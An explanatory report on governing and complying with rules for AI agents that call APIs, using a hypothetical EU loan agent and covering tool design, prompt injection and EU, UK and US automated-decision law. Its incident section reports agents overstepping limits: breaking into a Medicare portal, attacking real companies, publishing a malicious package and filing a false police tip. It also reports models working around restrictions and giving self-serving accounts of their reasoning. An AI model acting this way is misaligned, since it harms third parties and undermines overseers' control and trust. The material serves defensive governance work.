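# Governance and compliance mapping for AI agents that call APIs and read data

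## What is an AI agent that acts, and what does governing it involve?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. The tools are other programs that let the agent look up a customer's account, send an email, change a record or order a payment. Most such programs have an application programming interface (API), the set of requests other programs can make to read from them or act on them.

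Governing an agent means deciding what it may read and do, enforcing those limits, and keeping records that can show a regulator, an auditor or a customer that the firm followed the rules that apply to it. Much of this work is turning legal requirements into working procedures. For example, a statute may require "human intervention", and somebody has to implement that with a queue, a trained member of staff and a log.

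The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the four UK regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes agents from assistants by what they do with information. Many assistants can search the web or query an API, but an agent uses the results in a loop of planning and acting, which lets it complete multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

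### A lender's loan agent

Suppose a consumer lender in the EU runs an agent that handles small loans from application to payment. The agent has five tools:

- one reads the application, meaning the form and any documents the applicant uploads, such as payslips;
- one reads the applicant's account history, which shows income and spending;
- one queries the API of a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment;
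- one records a decision to accept or refuse a loan of up to €5,000;
- one orders the payment of an accepted loan.

The first three are also its data sources. None of the parts is unusual. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists profiling clients by transaction or credit history and summarising and classifying documents among banks' uses of AI.

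The applicant has the most at stake, since being wrongly refused can leave them with an unpaid bill, and being wrongly accepted can leave them with a debt they can't repay. But an account history also names employers, landlords and relatives, who did not apply for the loan. And if a fraudster applies in someone else's name, that person may not learn of the loan until the lender demands repayment.

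Loans of this size fall under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which drops the old €200 minimum and covers credit up to €100,000, according to *Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a guide for lending providers. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, as the law firm Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025) notes. According to a European Parliament summary, creditworthiness checks may use only relevant and proportionate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not draw on social networks. The lender therefore could not give the agent a sixth tool that checks applicants' social media, even if the tool predicted default well.

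### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a single request by an agent to an API, database or other program. The model itself cannot run anything. As Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the developer of the Claude models, explains, the model only produces a structured request, and other software carries it out. When the loan agent checks an applicant's credit record, this happens:

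1. The lender's software sends the model its instructions, the application and a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model responds with a proposed call, which consists of the name of the credit bureau tool and the arguments, here the applicant's name and date of birth.
3. The lender's software sends the request to the bureau's API together with a credential, a secret such as a key that identifies the caller and determines what the caller may do.
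4. The bureau's system checks the credential, finds the person's record and returns it.
5. The lender's software passes the result back to the model, which either proposes another call or gives its final answer.

The loop repeats as long as the model keeps proposing calls, and a single response can contain several. The model receives each tool's description and result, but never its code. It does not need the bureau's key, because the lender's software can add that in step 3. The software needs a second key to reach the model. A sample request in Anthropic's documentation includes one in its header.

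Nothing has happened in the outside world at the end of step 2, so a firm can set a boundary there, meaning a limit on what the agent may read or do that software outside the model enforces. Some tools don't give the firm this chance. When Claude uses Anthropic's own web search tool, Anthropic's servers run the search, and the customer's software usually gets no notice of the search until it is over.

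The bureau checks who is asking but cannot see why. A query that the model proposes because it misread something or someone tricked it arrives with the same valid key as any other, so the design of the tool matters a good deal. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide advises against having the model fill in anything the software already has. A refund tool, for example, can take the order number from the program's own records. If the lender's payment tool likewise takes the account number from a verified customer record, the model cannot send the money elsewhere.

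### Reading and changing

Three of the loan agent's five tools read data, and two change something. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat with the same arguments, or reaching outside a closed system. If a tool has no labels, software that follows the standard assumes the worst about all four. The safe-to-repeat label matters for money because ordering a payment twice may pay the loan twice, while looking up a credit record twice does little harm.

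These labels are only hints, because whoever runs a tool can mark it read-only and still have it delete files. The standard's maintainers tell developers to rely on other controls for safety guarantees.

Tools that only read data also carry risk, because a read request sends information. The loan agent's query tells the bureau that a named person has applied for credit, as the lender intends. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit the same property. A web page induces the agent to fetch an address on the attacker's site that contains a piece of private data, and the attacker then reads the data in the site's log. The agent changes nothing and may tell the user nothing, since loading an image in the background is enough to send the data.

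Disclosure needs no attacker, either. An agent that manages an inbox could forward a confidential email by mistake, as the DRCF points out.

The risk of a reading tool depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The Model Context Protocol maintainers use it to argue that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. The loan agent has access to private data (account histories) and is exposed to untrusted content (whatever applicants upload). Its outward channels are narrow, because the bureau query goes to one known company in a fixed format. If the agent also had a web browser to look up applicants' employers, it would have all three.

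### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in content that a model will read, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded document, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. It works because a language model processes its instructions and the content as a single sequence of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. A payslip uploaded to the loan agent could carry a similar line. Real attacks are often subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one, reported by outside researchers, that worked in half of the tests. It was written as a routine office email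 about a restructuring, with a passing mention that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, and advises designers to limit what a deceived model can do. OpenAI reaches much the same position by comparing the agent with a customer service worker. A company expects some customers to fool its staff, so its systems cap the refunds any one customer can get. The loan agent's €5,000 limit can contain the damage in the same way, but only if software outside the model enforces it. If the limit appears only in the model's instructions, an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore it.

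### Five levels of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they do without a person, and the DRCF sorts them into five levels:

- A *tool* does one thing on request, such as summarising a document, and takes no action outside.
- An *assistant* plans a few steps, uses approved software such as a search engine or calendar, and leaves it to the person to carry out what it proposes.
- An *operator* completes a bounded piece of work once a person has authorised it. It might submit an expense claim or open and close help-desk tickets.
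- A *collaborator* starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs a person's approval for high-impact decisions.
- An *autonomous actor* makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps subject to a budget limit and a kill switch.

In March 2026, the DRCF said that most practical deployments were at the assistant or operator level and that the top two levels were largely theoretical. That judgement is probably out of date.

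"Tool" and "operator" each have more than one meaning. "Tool" here means a whole system, while elsewhere it means a program that an agent calls. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which the DRCF cites, names its five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator in that paper is a person working with the least autonomous kind of agent. In the EU's AI Act, "operator" is a collective term for the companies that make, sell, import or use an AI system.

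Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, a point the DRCF's scale emphasizes less. The lender could use the same model and tools whether loan officers approve every decision or only watch the results.

As described, the loan agent is an operator in the DRCF's sense, in the middle of the scale. Ashurst's *DRCF*, a law firm's summary of the paper, says the regulatory implications grow with the level of autonomy. That seems right, but the level is a poor measure of what is at stake. An agent that files expense claims is also an operator, and a mistake there would annoy an employee, whereas the loan agent refuses people credit.

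### Rules, and who can enforce them

People in this field use "compliance" for several quite different things. The lender will meet five of them:

| Kind | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The EU AI Act; national laws that carry out the Consumer Credit Directive | Public authorities and courts |
| Regulators' guidance | The European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system | Nobody directly; authorities enforce the law that the guidance interprets |
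| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | A certification body, which can refuse or withdraw a certificate; customers, if a contract requires one |
| Voluntary framework | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST | Nobody, unless a contract or a law adopts it |
| Software tool | A program that blocks payments above a set amount | The firm that runs it, by technical means only |

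The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds firms directly, and national market surveillance authorities enforce it. The other law in the table is a directive, which requires each member state to pass its own law. The lender therefore has to follow the version that applies where it lends, such as the German or the Spanish one.

Guidance often has less legal force than it appears to. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, states that the guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not legally binding. A firm that ignores guidance still takes a risk, because guidance shows how the authority interprets the law. Some guidance also has a statutory basis, such as a forthcoming code on AI and automated decisions from the UK's data protection regulator. Ashurst expects that this code could carry weight as evidence in enforcement. The DRCF paper has less authority than any of these,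 since it states that it is not an indication of policy. But it records that all four regulators agree that agents do not fall outside existing UK law.

A software product can enforce a limit more reliably than any statute because it can, for example, block a payment before it goes out. But it has no authority to decide whether the limit is right.

### Who holds the duties, and how a firm shows it has met them

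The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the roles. A provider is the firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The lender is a deployer whether it buys the loan agent or builds it. If it buys the agent from a software company that sells it under the company's own name, the software company is the provider. If the lender builds the agent for its own use and under its own name, the lender is also the provider, because the Act counts a firm's own first use of its system as putting it into service.

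A firm needs a control and evidence to show that it has met a duty. A control is a technical or organisational measure, such as a spending cap or a quarterly review of access rights, meant to meet a stated objective. Evidence is the records or test results that show the control existed and worked during a given period. Compliance mapping means stating which controls and evidence meet which requirements, and how completely.

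Firms are most likely to skip the last phrase. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, an applicant whose creditworthiness check involves automated processing has a right to human intervention. Suppose the lender's control is a queue in which a loan officer reviews any decision an applicant contests, and its evidence is a log of each review's date, officer and outcome. An accurate mapping would mark the requirement as partly met, because neither the queue nor the log explains the assessment to the applicant. Article 18 of the directive, in the copy on the legal site LawPlayer, includes a clear explanation of the assessment, with its logic and risks, in the same right.

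## Why do agents that act need boundaries and records?

A firm needs more than a good model and careful instructions to govern an agent, because of five features of agents. Some of these features are mainly reasons to enforce limits outside the model, and others are equally reasons to keep records.

Some actions can't be undone. If the loan agent pays €5,000 to a fraudster, the lender can ask for the money back, but by then the fraudster has probably moved it. Even a perfect log of the payment would only help the lender explain the loss, not recover the money. Irreversibility is therefore almost entirely an argument for boundaries, especially ones that stop a call before it runs.

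An agent can also propose several tool calls in the time a loan officer needs to read one. An officer who had to approve every call would either hold up the work or stop reading them. So software has to check most calls against a boundary as they happen, and people have to review a sample from the record afterwards.

Agents often hold broad credentials because one key with access to everything is easier to set up than several narrow ones. If the loan agent's key to the account database works for every customer, one wrong call can expose the finances of someone who never applied for a loan. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. Shared credentials also make records less useful. If three programs use the same key, the lender can't tell from the database's log which of them read the account.

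Text that an agent reads can redirect it, as with the doctored payslip, so limits have to be enforced outside the model. The lender will also want to know afterwards which document caused the problem and whether other applicants uploaded the same one, which it can find out only if it kept a copy of what the agent read.

Finally, an agent chooses each step based on earlier results, so two runs on the same application may differ. A reviewer can't work out what it will do with a given input by reading its code, as they could with a conventional program. This is the best reason to keep a trace, the ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and approvals in one task, because the lender has no other way to find out what happened in a particular run. The lender also can't list and block every bad sequence of steps, so it does better to set boundaries on outcomes, such as the total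 the agent can pay out in a day or the accounts it can pay into.

All of this matters in practice because agents have strayed outside their intended limits, including in a series of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was asked to work out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. It couldn't find the figures and broke into a government website, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. The site was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which Services Australia runs.

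Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

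Boundaries failed at both the portal and the agent. The portal accepted commands from an unknown sender. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and evidently nothing else restricted it to reading public pages. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for access that it had not authorised, but the lack of authorisation did not technically prevent that access.

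OpenAI had a record of the run, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August while reviewing billions of old training and test runs. The company took another four weeks to tell Services Australia. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw the message a day and a half later. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'*, 2026).

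Accounts conflict on what the agent took. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while Stanciuc, writing after the company's apology, reports that the model stole some. This matters to Services Australia because it would have to replace any stolen credentials. An agency with good logs of its own can check whether credentials were taken without relying on the developer.

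OpenAI's models also got into other Australian sites in June. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used login credentials embedded in a public map. Stanciuc says agents used an unprotected key to download survey totals from Victoria's health department. OpenAI said that no records about individual patients or crimes left any agency. It has since disclosed a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry Over Agents' Access* (2026).

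### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns capture-the-flag tests, exercises in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access. In fact it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions also put no limit on where the model could look. Three models got into the systems of real organisations:

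- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four runs it attacked the company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted records, as Anthropic added in a fuller assessment in September.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. It had been online for about an hour, and 15 real systems had already run it.
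- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, with an early version of Opus 4.6.

The tests were not isolated from the internet, and Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The company switches off a model's usual cyber safeguards in such tests to measure what the model can do, and considers this safe only if the test is properly contained. In these cases, everyone relied on the containment without adequately checking it.

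Some tasks require internet access, so agents doing them can't be fully isolated and need other limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

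Anthropic also used the transcripts of the misconfigured tests to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure, because the models had reasoned that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. By September it had studied the transcripts more closely, re-run the models from various points in them, and concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. A firm that keeps only its agent's stated reasons could make the same mistake, so it should also keep records of what the agent read and did.

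### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four further kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity tests. Most of it was what the company calls persistence, where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

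The best-known case dates from 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the site contained no description of the killer.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions leaves out whatever its writers failed to think of. A shorter rule, such as allowing the agent to read pages but send nothing, would have blocked the form submission if software outside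 the model had enforced it.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the police website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. So the harm was small, and the police could confirm that themselves because the site had kept a record.

### How long discovery took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer told those affected | Delay |
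|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September | 83 days |
| Claude's cybersecurity tests (first three incidents) | From April | 27 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| False police tip | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |

The Philadelphia police said their delay was two months and called it "unacceptable". Services Australia also learned of its breach from the developer. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July disclosure by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

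In the Medicare case and the cybersecurity tests, the developers had the records all along. A breach in July prompted them to look, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, says the models were taking a test of their maximum cyber capability. OpenAI was slow to notice that breach too. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and someone had alerted the FBI.

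Searching records long after the fact is also hard. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no further cases of similar severity. Automated monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic says one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

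The lender will have far fewer traces, but it too has to decide what to look for. It could find a fault within a day by searching every night for payments that have no earlier credit bureau result.

Good records can also help a firm show that something did not happen. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, Anthropic said a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with the country's government systems. But outsiders depend on the firm to check its records and tell them what it finds. When a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, as Nolan (2026) recounts in Fortune.

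### Are ordinary IT controls enough?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes roughly the view that none of this requires anything new. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he describes the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about the attacker, and argues that 30-year-old security fundamentals still decide the outcome. On this view, firms need isolated networks, narrow credentials, well-maintained servers and logs, all of which they should have had anyway.

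The incidents largely support this. Isolation would have stopped the misconfigured tests from reaching anyone. Claude got into companies through weak passwords and pages that required no login, and OpenAI's agents used credentials left in public view. A human intruder could have exploited the same faults. A firm with faults like these should fix them before it buys anything marketed for AI agents.

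Ordinary access control determines only whether the holder of a credential may perform a given operation on a given resource. That is often enough for a conventional program, because a developer has already set the order and purpose of its operations in code. Nobody has done this for an agent. In one case, an agent sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a murder it had no information about. A rule about who may use the tip form can't capture that error, because the form needs no password and anyone may use it.

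The loan agent could go wrong in the same way. If the credit bureau's API is down, the agent might accept an applicant based on a payslip and order the payment instead of stopping. Both calls would carry valid keys and stay under €5,000, so access control would allow them. To stop the payment, the lender needs a policy check, in which software outside the model allows, blocks or holds a proposed call. This check has to consider whether the bureau returned a result earlier in the task.

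Because the route varies, a few clean tests are also weaker evidence than they would be for ordinary software. The research model that stopped its attack may have done so by chance. When Anthropic re-ran it from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the runs. In the UK tests, 34 of the 43 runs involved no action outside the intended scope. If each run independently has a 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, five runs in a row will all be clean about 31% of the time, and a rarer fault would be missed more often.

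Ordinary logs have a similar gap. The bureau's log records a valid query and the database's log records a valid read, but neither includes the line in a payslip that led the agent to make those requests. The objection is right that the techniques are familiar, since a developer can add that information to a log, but many firms will find that their existing logs don't contain it.

### Developers' tests and everyday business use

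Most of these incidents happened in developers' own tests or training, and some have little bearing on a lender. In the capture-the-flag exercises, people told the models to attack something and switched off the safeguards that normally prevent attacks. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The more useful lesson for a business from those tests is that two specialist firms were both wrong about whether a boundary was in place.

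The Medicare case is closer to office work. The model lacked the safeguards of a public product, but its task was a question about public spending that any analyst might ask. The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October are the closest. They arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection, according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026). The summary adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of them, but that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. A loan agent that can't open a payslip, or finds no bureau record for an applicant, faces the sort of obstacle that leads agents to persist.

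None of the cases gives a failure rate for business use. The 43 UK runs were attack exercises, and Anthropic's 481 million transcripts mix tests, training and other logs, so a lender can't estimate its losses from either. The lender is more exposed than the developers were in one respect, because its loan agent already holds working keys to customers' accounts and the payment system. The developers' agents had to break into other people's systems or find stray keys to do damage.

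## What must a firm do when software decides about people?

The loan agent can harm an applicant by refusing a loan they could have repaid, even if it never breaks into anything. The main EU rule on such decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

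The GDPR does not define "decision", and the EU Court of Justice reads the word broadly. "Solely" means that no person has a real influence on the outcome. Automated processing includes profiling, in which software evaluates someone from their personal data, for example to predict whether they will repay a debt. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or obligations, as cancelling a contract does. Other decisions can matter just as much to a person, and the GDPR's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application.

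The loan agent's refusals therefore fall under Article 22 if no loan officer takes part. Its acceptances do too, because a loan contract obliges the applicant to repay. If the lender considers only refusals, it will overlook the people it should not have lent to.

### When a credit score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that predict whether a person will repay. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method, kept the weightings secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in case C-634/21, that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

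The Court wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The bank would have to explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a firm can breach it even if nobody objects.

According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice set no percentage, so it is unclear how closely a lender has to follow a score before calculating the score counts as a decision. If the loan agent refuses everyone below a fixed score, the credit bureau is probably making automated decisions and needs a legal ground for them. The lender is still responsible for its own refusals, because they are automated too.

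### Which step of an agent's task is the decision?

The SCHUFA case involved two firms, but the same reasoning should apply to the steps inside one firm's agent. If the agent reads the file and recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer confirms nearly every recommendation with a click, the agent's recommendation is in effect the decision.

Earlier steps can settle the outcome too. If the agent can't open a payslip and closes the application as incomplete, the applicant gets no loan, even though the agent never called the tool that records decisions. If it flags possible fraud and moves the application to a queue that takes three weeks, the delay may amount to a refusal for someone with an urgent bill. Choosing which months of the account history to read is probably not a decision, but the lender may have to explain that choice as part of the reasoning. Ordering the payment normally just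 carries out the acceptance.

The lender can find these points by asking, for each step, whether a different result would have changed what the applicant got and whether a person would have reviewed the matter before the result took effect. Because an agent chooses its own steps, the lender should check real traces as well as the design documents, which may not mention the closed applications.

### What counts as human involvement?

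Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the software's decision, and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role in some of the decisions was little more than symbolic.

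A loan officer who sees only the agent's summary can't tell if the agent misread a payslip, so the officer needs to see the payslip too. The officer also needs enough time to review each application. Clearing 240 applications in an eight-hour day leaves two minutes for each.

Records of how often officers overturn the agent's decisions are useful but ambiguous, since a low rate may mean that the officers aren't checking them or that the agent is usually right. The lender could tell these apart by planting known errors in a few test applications and counting how many the officers catch.

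A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person has real involvement before it is made. An officer who reviews only the refusals that applicants contest provides one of the safeguards Article 22 requires, but all the original refusals remain automated. The AI Act's duty of human oversight is separate from both the involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22 and the review that Article 22 requires.

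### The exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Lenders tend to turn to the contract exception, but the authorities don't consider an automated decision "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well. A lender that employs loan officers will struggle to argue that it had to automate the decision, although the guidelines accept that a very large number of applications can make human involvement impractical. Consent must be freely given, so a lender relying on it would need to let applicants who refuse automation have a loan officer decide on the same terms.

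If the firm relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must provide the safeguards.

The Consumer Credit Directive's right to human intervention goes further, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. The lender owes it even to applicants whose files a loan officer properly reviewed.

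Article 22 sets a stricter limit for special categories of data, such as health, religion and trade union membership. A solely automated decision may not be based on these unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. Account histories contain such data because they show payments to clinics, churches and unions. If the model reads every transaction, the lender will find it hard to prove that the model ignored those payments. It is easier to have software remove them before the model reads the history.

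### What the lender has to explain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's creditworthiness too low. The customer asked for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that a firm might explain how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the secret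 against the person's right.

"Actually applied" is a hard requirement for an agent to meet. The model can write a fluent reason for any refusal, but Anthropic's experience with Claude suggests that the lender shouldn't rely on that reason. The lender should base its explanation on the trace, which at least shows what the agent read.

The Court's suggestion is also harder to follow when the agent's answer varies between runs. To test whether income affected the decision, the lender would have to run the application many times at different incomes. Suppose the agent accepts the applicant in 19 of 20 runs at €2,400 a month and in 4 of 20 at €2,200. The lender can then say roughly where income mattered, but it has also found that identical applications get different answers. It could avoid much of this trouble by using the model only to extract figures from the documents and having a fixed rule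 in ordinary software accept or refuse the applicant.

### Duties that begin with reading

Most of the GDPR applies as soon as the agent reads personal data, even if it never decides anything.

Purpose limitation means that a firm collects data for specified purposes and does not use it for incompatible ones. An agent makes this principle easy to breach, because a tool built for one task works equally well for others. The tool that reads account histories for loan applications could also identify potential insurance customers for the lender, and the API would not block that use. NAVEX, a compliance software company, quotes advice from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that firms should specify a purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use.

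Data minimisation limits the data to what that purpose requires. For the loan agent, this depends mostly on tool design. A tool could return three months of income and regular outgoings instead of every transaction, which would also keep most data about the applicant's relatives and landlords out of the model's input. Article 25 of the GDPR requires minimisation by default, covering how much data a firm collects, how long it stores the data and who can access it.

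The lender also needs a data protection impact assessment before it starts. In it, a firm describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. Article 35 requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An assessment written for an agent with five tools covers little of the risk from a sixth, so the lender should revise it before adding one.

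Finally, people can ask what data a firm holds about them and get a copy, normally within a month. The agent's traces contain personal data, so the request covers them too. Relatives who appear in an applicant's account history have the same right. The lender must therefore be able to search its traces by person and remove other people's details before sending a copy.

### Will the EU change Article 22?

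The EU has not amended Article 22, but the European Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects around February 2027.

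The Commission's text replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which a firm may take them. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that this moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had a similar worry, since the Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restores the language of a right.

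But the June draft keeps the change that matters more to lenders, under which a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would remove the main doubt about the contract exception, because the lender could no longer lose the argument merely for employing loan officers. The lender would still owe applicants the same safeguards. The draft's preamble also says that firms should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

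The draft would also let firms charge for or refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. It would replace the national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment with a common EU list.

### The UK, California and Colorado

| Rule | Decisions it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meet one of three exceptions; offer human intervention and a way to contest | May 2018 |
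| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No meaningful human involvement, with the same kinds of effect | Tell people about the decision; let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention | 5 February 2026 |
| California: regulations on automated decision-making technology | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on lending, housing, education, work or healthcare | Give notice before use; allow an opt-out or an appeal to a person; explain on request | 1 January 2027 for systems already in use |
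| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Software materially influences a decision on lending or another listed subject | Give notice; explain adverse decisions; allow correction and human review | 1 January 2027 |

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the 2025 Act replaced Article 22 of the UK version. A UK lender no longer has to fit ordinary loan decisions into one of three exceptions. It can usually rely on its legitimate interests, as long as it provides the safeguards. Strict limits remain for special categories of data, so clinic payments in an account history are as much of a problem for a UK lender as for an EU one.

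California's regulations are the most precise about human involvement. The reviewer has to know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions would make a useful checklist for the lender's own officers. Much consumer lending will fall outside the regulations, though, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that financial firms collect under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

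Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required firms to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the Act in May 2026 with a narrower law focused on notices and review. A firm with customers there should check the text again before January.

The laws diverge most when a competent loan officer makes the decision with the agent's help. That decision falls outside the EU, UK and Californian rules on automated decisions, but Colorado's law still covers it if the agent's output materially influenced the officer. So a lender that also operates in Colorado can't rely on a human reviewer to exempt its decisions from all of these laws.

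### What the UK regulator is asking about agents

None of these laws was written with agents in mind, and the ICO is now working out how its rules apply to them. Its call for evidence, open from 8 October to 20 November 2026, creates no binding duties. According to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), the 37-page document covers six themes and sets out the difficulty, the ICO's expectations and the evidence it wants for each.

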